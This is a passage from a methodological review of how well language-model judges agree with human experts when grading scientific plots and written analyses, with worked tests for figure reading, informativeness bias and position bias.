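Krippendorff's alpha among the twelve experts was 0.669. Two consistently differed from the rest, and alpha rose to 0.719 without them. Ai and colleagues used the other ten as the standard for the judges. Dropping the people who disagree most always raises agreement, so the increase does not show that these two were wrong.

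The next table compares the average of the ten experts with the average of five runs of each judge. Root mean square error is like mean absolute error but gives more weight to large errors.

| Judge | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.54 | 2.14 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
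| GPT-5.2 | 1.69 | 2.39 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The intraclass correlation among the ten experts was 0.723. With this value as r, the formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.83 for an eleventh expert. The two best judges come close to that, which is a good result. A single run of a judge would probably do slightly worse than the average of five runs.

An average error of 1.5 points is still large for someone who wants feedback on one picture. The differences between the three judges' correlations could easily be due to chance, especially since several of the 65 scores come from the same picture. Ai and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 as their main judge because it had the smallest errors and the most stable scores, which is a reasonable way to choose among judges with similar correlations.

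All the graded pictures came from agents running one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the study does not compare how the experts and the judge rank different systems. It is therefore more direct evidence for the judge's scores on individual criteria than for the benchmark's leaderboard.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

The three judges had an alpha of 0.817 among themselves, higher than the experts' 0.719. The judges' figure comes from 15 sets of scores, five from each model, so it partly measures how well each model agrees with itself. Of the 105 pairs of sets, 30 come from the same model. If those 30 pairs agreed perfectly, alpha between different models would be only about 0.74. The actual value is probably between 0.74 and 0.82, so the judges may be only slightly more consistent than the experts.

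Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. A measurement is consistent if it comes out the same when repeated or when made by a different grader, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is consistent but not valid, and a second scale with the same fault would agree with it.

Language models learn from much of the same text and can share the same faults, so two judges can agree and still both be wrong. In the DataClawEval comparison, the two judges' average scores for HiveSQL programs were about a point apart, but both were more than 16 points above the scripts' average.

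Agreement among judges is still worth measuring because disagreement reveals errors. If two judges give the same plot a 3 and a 9, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who both give it a 9 could both be wrong, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the score is correct.

### Detailed rubrics and levels of error

*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with human annotators on 210 visualization tasks. In these tasks, agents build spreadsheet charts and dashboards, adapt existing charts to new data, or ask questions about a vague request before plotting. Experts spent about six hours writing each rubric, which divides a task into small items. The team also examined outputs from five models to make sure the rubrics allowed for different good solutions.

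| Compared with human grades | Ranking of systems (Kendall's tau) | Whole tasks (intraclass correlation) | Single rubric items (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 1.0 | 0.932 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.850 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.842 | 0.815 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.799 | 0.778 |

All five judges agree closely with people, but a human annotator agrees even more closely. A judge with a kappa of 0.821 falls 0.179 short of perfect agreement, nearly twice the human shortfall of 0.097. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the most capable model is not necessarily the best judge.

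The perfect rankings are weaker evidence than they look because they involve only five agents. Every judge gave one of these, a small Qwen model, less than half the score of any other, so four of the ten pairs were easy to rank. GPT-4o's lower tau comes from a single swapped pair, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the main judge separated by only 0.31 points out of 100. In two of the four kinds of task, a rule-based check of the data normally supplies half of the score, which makes the judges look more alike if the ranking includes it.

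The closest test to research practice comes from Joseph, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *ASTROVISBENCH*, where language models write plotting code for astronomy notebooks. Professional astronomers compared each plot and its code with the originals, and chose one of three levels:

- **No error:** the plot conveys the same key information as the original.
- **Minor error:** a small change to the code, or a clearer request, would fix the plot.
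- **Major error:** the plot conveys very different information from what the request asked for.

These levels describe the consequences of an error, so a harmless change of colour or axis range need not count against a plot. Even so, five of the astronomers often disagreed when they graded the same 60 plots from 30 tasks. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.53, and the Spearman correlation between pairs of astronomers averaged 0.69. They agreed even less about which of two plots at the same level was better, with a kappa of 0.44.

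The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.822 with the five astronomers' average score and 0.828 with their majority verdict. This is roughly as well as another astronomer would do, since a sixth astronomer would be expected to correlate at about 0.80 with the average of the five. The correlation of 0.69 between pairs of astronomers is not a fair comparison, because an average of five scores is less noisy than one astronomer's score.

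That estimate may be slightly too high, because Joseph and colleagues used these same plots to choose the best of five judges. They also had astronomers grade 210 other plots, which could be used to test the chosen judge again. The choice of standard mattered more for a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose correlation was 0.749 with the average score but only 0.586 with the majority verdict.

### Weaker agreement on everyday material

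Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, found a much larger gap between models and human graders on charts and dashboards from the web, most of them not scientific. The graders scored each image from 1 to 5 on faithful presentation of data, readability, insight and three aspects of visual design. Compared with the human scores on 648 test images, GPT-5's overall scores had a mean absolute error of 0.553 and a correlation of 0.428. GPT-4o had a higher correlation (0.482) but also a larger error (0.610). The larger error was probably due to more generous scoring, since GPT-4o's average score was 3.53, compared with 3.36 for GPT-5 and 3.13 for the human graders.

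An error of about half a point sounds small on a five-point scale, but it isn't small for these images, because the human scores do not vary much. A judge's mean squared error cannot be lower than (1 − r²) times the variance of the human scores, where r is the judge's correlation with them. The best judge in the study, described below, had a mean squared error of 0.286 and a correlation of 0.687. The variance is therefore at most

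0.286 / (1 − 0.687²) = 0.54.

A useless judge that gave every image the average human score would have a mean squared error equal to this variance. Eleven of the twelve general-purpose models did worse than 0.54. GPT-5, at 0.486, may have done slightly better.

Averaged over the twelve models, the mean absolute error was 1.01 for fidelity, the faithful presentation of data, and about 0.76 for the aesthetic criteria. These results do not support Xie and colleagues' description of the models as relatively strong on fidelity and weakest on aesthetics. The correlation between GPT-5's fidelity scores and people's was 0.255 overall and close to zero for dashboards. Fidelity is the criterion that matters most in scientific work, so the models' poor performance on it is the most worrying result in the study.

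The team then trained open models to predict the human scores, using 2,163 other images from the collection. For the best of these, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training cut the mean absolute error from 0.847 to 0.421 and raised the correlation from 0.341 to 0.687, well above GPT-5's. Part of the drop in error came from lower scores overall, with the model's average falling from 3.89 to 3.11. But lowering every score by the same amount would not change the correlation, so the model also got better at telling good charts from bad ones.

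The trained judge was also useful for a different task, giving feedback to a chart-making system. Its feedback raised the quality scores of seven generating models by an average of 6.07 points, while feedback from the same judge before training lowered them by 2.39. A laboratory with a few thousand expert grades of its own could try the same approach, although a judge trained on web charts may not transfer to microscope images or spectra.

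*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) also found limited agreement on everyday requests for text, images, audio or video. People marked each output right or wrong without seeing a rubric. Gemini 3 Flash graded the same outputs one rubric criterion at a time, and an output counted as right only if it passed every criterion. The verdicts matched in 70.8% of 1,499 cases. Scott's pi, which is like Cohen's kappa but assumes that both graders use each label at the same rate, was 0.41. For images alone it was 0.28.

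Patel and colleagues also found that when the judge was stricter than the person, the rubric had usually left out an acceptable answer. When the judge was more lenient, the task was often to edit a picture, and the judge passed an edit that did not faithfully preserve the original, even though it had the original to compare. A scientific judge could make a similar mistake if an agent changed a curve while recolouring a figure.

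### Why the results differ

The headline numbers range from 0.41 to 0.83, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | What people graded | Scale | Best general-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Scientific visualizations, by specific criteria | 0 to 10 | Pearson 0.81 |
| Meng and colleagues (DV-World) | Data visualizations, by detailed rubric items | Points per item | Weighted kappa 0.82 |
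| Joseph and colleagues | Astronomy plots, by severity of error | Three levels | Spearman 0.83 |
| Xie and colleagues | Web charts, by general quality | 1 to 5 | Pearson 0.48 |
| Patel and colleagues | Everyday requests, without a rubric | Right or wrong | Scott's pi 0.41 |

The task probably explains much of the difference. In the studies of scientific visualization and astronomy, the judge compared a result with a picture known to be good. Xie and colleagues asked the judge to assess a single chart on its own, which depends on what people consider good design.

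Precise rubrics also help. The DV-World graders and judges worked through the same list of small items, while the people in Patel and colleagues' study had no list. Sharing the rubric with people shows whether the judge applies it as they do, while withholding it shows whether the judge and rubric together match what people consider a good answer. An evaluator who uses a shared rubric should therefore ask a few experts for an overall verdict before showing them the rubric. If those verdicts often contradict the rubric scores, the rubric may be missing something important.

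The judge and human experts can agree more easily when failures are clear. The best agents in DV-World scored only about 40 to 50 points out of 100, so many rubric items probably involved missing or plainly wrong work. Web charts are mostly finished, and the differences between them are subtler.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. In Patel and colleagues' results, raw agreement was about the same for video (74.4%) as for audio (73.6%), but Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 for video and 0.45 for audio. These figures imply that about three quarters of the video verdicts were the same label, so more of the agreement could have come from chance. Replacing the strict rule for combining criteria with the best alternative cut-off raised overall agreement only to 73.2%.

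### The expert ratings in AnaBench

There is much less evidence on whether the judge agrees with experts about written analysis of scientific figures. Guo and colleagues had experts and the judge evaluate a baseline and an improved agent on the same five criteria.

| Grader | Baseline (%) | Improved agent (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 54.15 | 63.04 | 8.89 |
| Experts | 57.43 | 67.58 | 10.15 |
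| Judge minus experts | −3.28 | −4.54 | −1.26 |

The experts confirmed the main result, that the improved agent writes better analyses. On average, they saw a slightly larger improvement than the judge did. This is reassuring, because tailoring drafts to the judge's criteria could have raised only the judge's scores.

The judge scored both systems lower than the human experts did, and the gap was larger for the better system. Two systems are too few to show whether the gap generally grows with quality, which an evaluator would need to know before correcting for it.

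The team's alpha measures agreement only among the experts, so we don't know how well the judge agrees with them on individual analyses. The agreement could be good, or the judge could overrate half of the analyses and underrate the rest, with most of the errors cancelling in the average. If the judge has already graded the same analyses as the experts, the team would only need to calculate a correlation and a mean absolute error for each criterion to find out.

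The experts gave the authors' own published passages an average of 93.78%, which helps in interpreting the other scores. The improved agent scored about 26 points lower.

Guo and colleagues report no judge score for the authors' passages. Such a score would mean little with the usual prompt, because the judge would be comparing each passage with itself. A more informative test would have both experts and the judge grade a second specialist's analyses of the same figures. If the experts give them 90% and the judge 65%, the judge is probably penalizing good analyses for differing from the reference.

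### Where experts are a weak standard

The judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with the experts. Experts differ in background and taste, as the astronomers' kappa of 0.53 shows, and the majority can be wrong. Suppose one of ten graders works with a particular instrument and notices that an axis has the wrong units. That person's low score will barely change the average, and a rule that removes outliers might discard it.

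Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking for a short reason with each score, as Joseph and colleagues did. Once all the experts have graded independently, they can discuss the outputs they disagree on most. Evaluators should keep the original scores for measuring agreement, because scores given after a discussion are no longer independent. If they exclude an expert, the report should include the results with and without that person.

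Experts can also miss errors that are invisible in the output. Xie and colleagues usually had no source data for their web charts, so their graders judged by eye whether each chart represented its data faithfully. They could spot a truncated axis, but not invented values in a bar chart. The amount of expertise behind "expert" scores can also vary. In this study, 603 crowdworkers gave the initial ratings, which three people with experience in visualization then reviewed.

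AstroVisBench checks for calculation errors separately. For tasks that process data, software runs the model's code and the original code, then compares the variables that the later plot depends on. Astronomers and the judge grade the plots. Other evaluators could also use experts only for qualities that a script cannot check.

If no script is possible, experts could grade some outputs twice, first from the figure and text alone and then with the data and code. The number of changed grades would show how much they miss without the data and code. The evaluator can also plant known errors in 20 good analyses and mix them into the sample. If the experts catch 12 and the judge catches 15, the judge was right in some of its disagreements with the experts.

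## Testing whether the judge uses the figure

Suppose the curve in a plot peaks at 30, and an agent writes a detailed analysis that puts the peak at 50. A multimodal judge could give this analysis a high grade for three reasons. It might misread the peak as being near 50. It might read the plot correctly when asked, but accept the agent's description when grading. Or it might reward the analysis for being more detailed than a short, correct one, even though the plot contradicts it. A sharper image can help only with misreading, so an evaluator needs to know which fault the judge has.

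| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the image | Ask where the curve peaks, without showing an analysis | The judge gives the wrong value |
| Following the answer | Ask the same question, then have the judge grade the sentence "the curve peaks at 50" | The judge answers 30 but accepts the sentence |
| Rewarding a fuller answer | Have the judge compare a detailed analysis that says 50 with a short one that says 30 | The judge rejects the bare sentence but prefers the detailed analysis |

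### Misreading the image or following the answer

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges fail to penalize an answer that contradicts the image. They kept the image the same and used a language model to alter visible details in a correct answer, such as a colour, a count or a position, without changing the reasoning or style. The judge failed if it scored the altered answer at least as high as the correct one.

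To find the cause, the team also asked each judge the original question about the image. They counted a failure as misreading if the judge got this question wrong, and as following the answer if it got the question right.

| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Followed the answer (%) | All failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
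| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

For the first two judges, more than half of the failures were on images the judge could apparently read. This split is rough because a model can answer a question correctly by luck or incorrectly through bad reasoning. All three judges are small, so a larger judge may have quite different failure rates.

The untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained a reasoning error as well as wrong visual details. Their accuracy dropped by over 10 points when only the visual details were wrong. A test whose altered answers contain reasoning errors will therefore overstate how well a judge reads the figure.

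Perception-Judge is Flex-Judge trained further on about 3,000 examples. Each example had a correct answer, one with a visual error, and one with both visual and reasoning errors, and the training rewarded the model for ranking them in that order. The model's rate of following the answer fell by 6.5 points and its rate of misreading fell by 2.7, so it mainly got better at using what it could already see. The team made the training errors in much the same way as the test errors, so the gain could be smaller on mistakes that agents make by themselves.

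The evidence that this training improves grading in general is weaker. Park and colleagues report that the trained judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.466, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o's figure is a plain average of correlations on 14 datasets. The trained judge's plain average is 0.350, up from 0.303 before training but well below GPT-4o's. On the chart dataset, its correlation rose from 0.513 to 0.545, but its accuracy on pairs (counting ties) fell from 0.403 to 0.384.

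An ablation that retrained the model on different data also suggests that the planted errors had little effect on overall agreement. Training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, and pairs with planted errors raised it to 0.458.

### Rewarding the fuller answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies the preference for fuller answers, which it calls informativeness bias. An answer is more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply, through explanations, facts, context or examples. In one case, on a question about the name of a park, the judge preferred an answer that invented a name over one that correctly stated that the picture didn't show the name. When asked the question directly, the same model also answered that the name could not be determined.

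To measure the bias, the team had GPT-4o read pairs of answers without the image and pick the more informative one. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. A judge that always picks the more informative answer would have a bias of 100 points.

The table gives results on the pairs Chen and colleagues collected for *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

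| Judge | Accuracy when people preferred the fuller answer (%) | Accuracy when they preferred the less full one (%) | Bias (points) | Second accuracy after the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 44.4 |

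All five judges did worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Overall accuracy obscures this because these pairs make up only 32% of the benchmark. GPT-4o scores 66% on the original mix but would score about 56% if the two kinds of pairs were equally common. A judge with a small bias can still be inaccurate. Phi-4-multimodal has the smallest bias of the five and also the lowest overall accuracy.

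People can prefer a less informative answer because it is concise, so not all of these errors involve the image. Length also explains part of the bias. When the team padded the shorter answer to match the longer one without adding information, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. The true effect of length may be larger, because the repetition in a padded answer could make the judge less likely to choose it.

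Zou and colleagues also had the judges grade the pairs without images. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image improved accuracy by at most 4 points and sometimes lowered it by up to 1 point. These small differences don't justify their conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images, because the text alone is often enough to pick the better answer, and an average can hide verdicts that changed in opposite directions. Removing the image also increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points, so the judges were using it to some extent. An evaluator should compare the two accuracies and also count how many verdicts change.

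Their remedy, BIRCH, adds a step before the comparison. The judge corrects both answers against the image, removes claims the image does not support, and merges the results into one text. It then compares the original answers with this text. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points for the eight judges tested, and the extra step roughly doubled the running time. But the judges were still close to chance when people preferred the less informative answer. In one failure, the fuller answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge copied the wrong value into its corrected text.

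### Removing or replacing parts of the input

*MM-JudgeBias*, by Lee, Park and Im (2026), tests judges that score one answer at a time. Its 1,804 samples come from 29 benchmarks. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes to the input.

Five changes should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, doing both, substituting an unrelated question, or substituting an unrelated image. If y is the original score and z the new one, the measure for these changes is the average of

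max(y − z, 0) / (y − 1).

A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5, and a fall to the minimum gives 1.

The other four changes should make no difference. They are adding a detailed caption to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task, altering the image without changing its meaning, and writing words from the question on the image. Here the measure is the average of

1 − |y − z| / max(y − 1, 10 − y),

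which is 1 if the score stays the same.

Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows five of them and the average over all settings. Higher numbers are better.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question | Harmless image change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.842 |
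| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.887 |
| Average of all settings | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.835 |

At these rates, if an answer scored 9 with the correct image, Gemini 3 Pro would give it about 1.7 with a black image, and GPT-5.1 would give it about 7.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences between developers show that a judge's general ability does not reliably predict whether it checks the image.

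An unrelated question, by contrast, scored 0.976 on average. The judges were much better at detecting answers that did not fit the question than answers that did not fit the image.

GPT-4.1 mini, which graded the analyses in AnaBench, had the lowest score of all with a black image. Its 0.049 may even be pure noise, because the measure counts falls in the score and ignores rises. The variance between its repeated scores was 0.5. If two scores for the same answer differed only by that much noise, the measure would still come out at about 0.05 for answers that score around 9. So even if Guo and colleagues did attach the figures, they may have had little influence on the grades. (The AnaBench judge also had a reference, which these judges did not.)

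Extended reasoning usually helped. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's result with a black image from 0.539 to 0.680, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.336 to 0.177. Like text-only judges, the judges were also influenced by the order and length of answers and favored their own.

A judge that must score an answer about a black image has no good option, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test and let the judges abstain. Three judges abstained on 6.5% to 26.1% of samples. When the team excluded these samples, the average for the three changes that remove information fell, from 0.223 to 0.153 for GPT-5 mini. But abstaining is the right response when the figure is missing, so an evaluator should count it as a success.

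In SciVisAgentBench, the agent's output is usually a picture with no prose, so a judge is less able to be swayed by the answer's text. Ai and colleagues still found that judges were more likely to disagree with experts when a criterion required scientific interpretation or several steps of reasoning from visual evidence. They give these limits as a reason for adding fixed checks of data and software settings. Their tests of score stability never swapped in a wrong picture, so the tests do not show whether a judge would notice one.

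### A test an evaluator can run

This test combines the methods above and needs about 100 figures.

1. For each figure, choose an analysis that an expert has confirmed is accurate. An analysis that already scores near the minimum has no room to fall.
2. Grade it twice with the correct figure, once with no figure, and once with a mismatched figure. The two gradings with the correct figure show how much the score varies by chance.
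3. Make three altered copies of the analysis with one error each, in a value, an axis or a trend. Grade them with the correct figure.
4. In separate calls, ask the judge about each altered detail without showing it any analysis.

For the plot that peaks at 30, the three copies could look like this:

| Error | Correct text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The curve peaks at 30 | The curve peaks at 50 |
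| Axis | The horizontal axis shows minutes | The horizontal axis shows seconds |
| Trend | The curve falls after the peak | The curve keeps rising after 30 |

A language model can write the altered copies. Park and colleagues had a model list three to six visible details that the question did not reveal, change some of them, and keep the original format. They discarded any version that still reached the correct final answer. A person should also check that the error is visible at the resolution the judge receives, and that the passage does not contradict itself. If the passage puts the peak at 50 but later describes a decline from 30 onwards, a judge could find the error without looking at the plot.

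The mismatched figure should be of the same type as the original, ideally with similar axes, because most judges would probably notice if a spectrum were replaced with an unrelated photograph. If the evaluator has the data, they can redraw the plot with the peak at 50 and leave the analysis unchanged. Any change in the grade beyond the usual noise must then come from the figure.

A reference that mentions the altered detail would spoil the test, because the judge could find the error by comparing the analysis with the reference. When the figure is mismatched, the judge could also reasonably keep the grade high, since the analysis still matches the reference. The evaluator should run the test without the reference first, then with it to see how the full setup performs.

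The test takes 1,000 calls: 400 for the original analyses, 300 for the altered copies and 300 for the direct questions. It would cost about $450 at the 45 cents per judgment that Guo and colleagues paid, and probably less because the direct questions are short.

For each criterion, the report should give the average change in score without the figure and with the mismatched one. For each type of planted error, it should give the detection rate, which is the share of altered copies that score lower than the original. If the judge lowers the score for 70 of 100 altered copies, but also for 20 of 100 unaltered analyses when it grades them again, the detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. With 100 errors of one type, the 95% confidence interval for a 70% detection rate is about 60% to 78%.

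A judge grading on a scale from 0 to 2 may detect a small error and still not lower the grade. The evaluator can ask it to list any errors before grading, and count how often the list includes the planted error, separately from the grade.

### How to read the result

A score that stays the same without the figure is a fault only if the criterion depends on the figure.

| Criterion | No figure | Mismatched figure | One planted error |
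|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Should fall, or the judge should abstain | Should fall sharply | Should fall |
| Completeness | Should fall, or the judge should abstain | Should fall | Should barely change |
| Clarity | Should not change | Should not change | Should not change |
| Format | Should not change | Should not change | Should not change |

A missing section heading or a broken LaTeX table is an error whatever the figure shows, so the format grade should stay the same when the figure changes. If it falls along with the accuracy grade, the judge is probably letting one criterion affect another, and grading each criterion in a separate call may help. An average over all the criteria would hide these differences.

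Some judges keep the accuracy grade high when the figure is missing but lower it when the figure is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this in *MM-JudgeBias*, with 0.291 for a black image and 0.809 for an unrelated one. Such a judge may be usable if the software confirms that every request includes its figure.

A judge that rejects mismatched figures but misses planted errors is more worrying. It can tell that an analysis belongs to a different plot, but not that the peak is at 30 instead of 50. Removing the image would not reveal this weakness, and an agent is more likely to get details wrong than to describe the wrong plot. The direct questions then show whether the judge is misreading the plot or relying on the answer instead.

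To test whether the judge prefers fuller answers, the evaluator can shorten the correct analysis to a sentence or two and have the judge compare it, in both orders, with the full analysis altered to contain a wrong value. The instructions should state that a wrong value outweighs missing detail, because otherwise the judge could reasonably interpret the rubric as favoring the longer text.

### Remedies and their limits

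One remedy is to have the judge read values from the plot before it grades. A general description is not enough. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o first write a caption, or answer the question itself and use that answer as a reference. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.8% with the caption and to 65.1% with its own answer, because the captions and reference answers often left out details that appeared in the answers it was judging.

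The questions need to match the claims in the analysis without revealing the claimed values. One model call can turn "the curve peaks at 50" into "where does the curve peak?", and a second call can answer this from the figure alone. If the answer is 30, a script compares 30 with 50, using a tolerance that suits the plot. The length and confidence of the analysis cannot affect this comparison, but a misreading of the figure can.

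A simpler option is to tell the judge to inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn. Lee and colleagues found that this raised the average over all nine changes from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The instruction barely helped LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained as a judge.

No prompt can make up for a model misreading the picture, and current models still misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

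The questions included counting the mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Reading a scientific plot takes similar skills, such as counting points or matching a line to its legend. The questions came from prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary figures.

Having the judge read the same value several times can reveal an unstable reading, but not one that is wrong every time. A second model may also miss a consistent error, because it may fail for the same reason. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, when five or more models got a task wrong, a median of 80% of those models shared one cause of failure.

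If the judge is given the data behind a plot, it doesn't have to read values from the image. A script can find the maximum, for example, and the judge can use it to grade the interpretation. But published figures often come without their data, and any data supplied must match what the figure shows, including any smoothing or exclusions. The judge also still needs the image to catch faults in the plot itself, such as an axis labelled in the wrong units, which the data file wouldn't reveal.

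If the software shrinks images before the model receives them, tick labels can become unreadable, and enlarging part of the figure can help. The judge should also get the full figure, because a close-up of the peak may cut off the axis that gives its position. Enlargement cannot restore detail missing from the original file or correct a judge that relies on the answer instead of the figure. Repeating the planted-error test with the enlarged images will show whether the detection rate improves enough to justify sending the extra images.

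## Testing for effects of order, length and earlier scores

Even when a judge reads a figure correctly, its verdict can depend on things unrelated to the quality of the analysis. It may give an output a higher score because it comes first or is padded, or give a score close to one the output received earlier. An evaluator can test for each effect by changing only the order, the length or the earlier score, then grading again.

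### Order in pairwise comparison

Position bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by the order in which outputs or criteria appear. Zheng and colleagues measured it in 2023 by swapping the order of the two answers in each pair and counting how often the judge still chose the same answer. Most of their text-only judges favoured the answer shown first.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it is given the same prompt again. Position consistency is how often it picks the same output after the two outputs swap places, and preference fairness is whether it leans towards the first or the second slot. The paper's final version covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments of text.

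Newer judges still differ widely in how much answer order affects them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 text-only judges compare chat answers in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It averaged 3.6 points for the ten models in the paper's newest group and 6.2 for the other eleven. But GPT-5.4 had a larger gap (8.3 points) than the much older GPT-4o (4.5).

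Whether a judge favours the first or second response can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries of news articles, and its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 273 of these, and the one shown first in both orders for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary by 794 pairs to 1, although its order bias on chat answers was only 4.1 points in the study by Norman and colleagues. A bias measured on another task is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will treat scientific figures.

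Multimodal judges also show position bias. Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on 200 samples from *MM-JudgeBias* and found that five judges varied widely in robustness. The judges in *Flex-Judge* (2025) chose the first response more often than people did and declared fewer ties. The evidence closest to scientific figures comes from Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), whose paper on judging answers about charts is also called *Judging the Judges*. Of the small open models they tested, Qwen2-VL-7B had the least position bias, while a LLaVA-Next model of similar size had a lot.

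### A worked swap test

Suppose an evaluator compares agents A and B on 200 figures. The judge sees each pair of analyses twice, once in each order, and must pick a winner each time.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 90 |
| B wins both times | 50 |
| The analysis shown first wins both times | 45 |
| The analysis shown second wins both times | 15 |

The judge picks the same analysis in both orders for 90 + 50 = 140 of the 200 pairs, so its consistency is 70%. When A comes first, it wins the 90 pairs it always wins and the 45 that go to the first slot, for a total of 135, or 67.5%. When A comes second, it wins the same 90 and the 15 that go to the second slot, for a total of 105, or 52.5%. A's average win rate across the two orders is 60%.

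An evaluator who always showed A first would overstate A's win rate by 7.5 percentage points. Norman and colleagues' measure of order bias gives the same figure, since the option shown first wins 230 of the 400 comparisons, or 57.5%, which is 7.5 points above an even split.

Evaluations should report consistency and tilt separately. If the 60 inconsistent pairs were split evenly, 30 to each slot, the tilt would be zero, but the judge's verdict would still change with the order on 30% of pairs. In multimodal tests, *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) also reports pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first output has an ordinary accuracy of about 50% when the order is random, but a pair accuracy of 0%.

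Close pairs flip more often because a small advantage for one slot can outweigh a small difference in quality. Suppose the judge adds half a point to whichever output is shown first. If A is better by 2 points, it leads by 2.5 when shown first and by 1.5 when shown second, so it wins both times. If A is better by only 0.3 points, it leads by 0.8 when shown first but trails by 0.2 when shown second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), citing Shi and colleagues, describes position bias as strongest when the quality gap is small. Close pairs are often the comparisons an evaluator cares about most, such as an agent before and after a minor change.

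Averaging the two orders removes the position bias because each agent appears equally often in each position, but it doesn't remove the noise. For the 60 inconsistent pairs, the two verdicts cancel and leave no evidence about which analysis is better. Using both orders doubles the number of calls but lowers the standard error of A's win rate only from 3.3 points to 2.9.

If the goal is only to rank the two agents, and more figures are available, it would be better to use the 400 calls on 400 different figures and randomize the order of each pair. The judge's tilt toward one position still averages out, and the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. Showing both orders is better when the individual verdicts matter, because it identifies the pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The evaluator can record those as ties or send them to an expert.

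### Order in rankings and rubrics

Four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways, compared with two for a pair, so an evaluator who uses batch ranking can rotate the list instead of trying every order. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each output in each slot once. It may also help not to ask for the whole ranking at once. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias of the list methods tested, and a method with an intermediate step produced the least.

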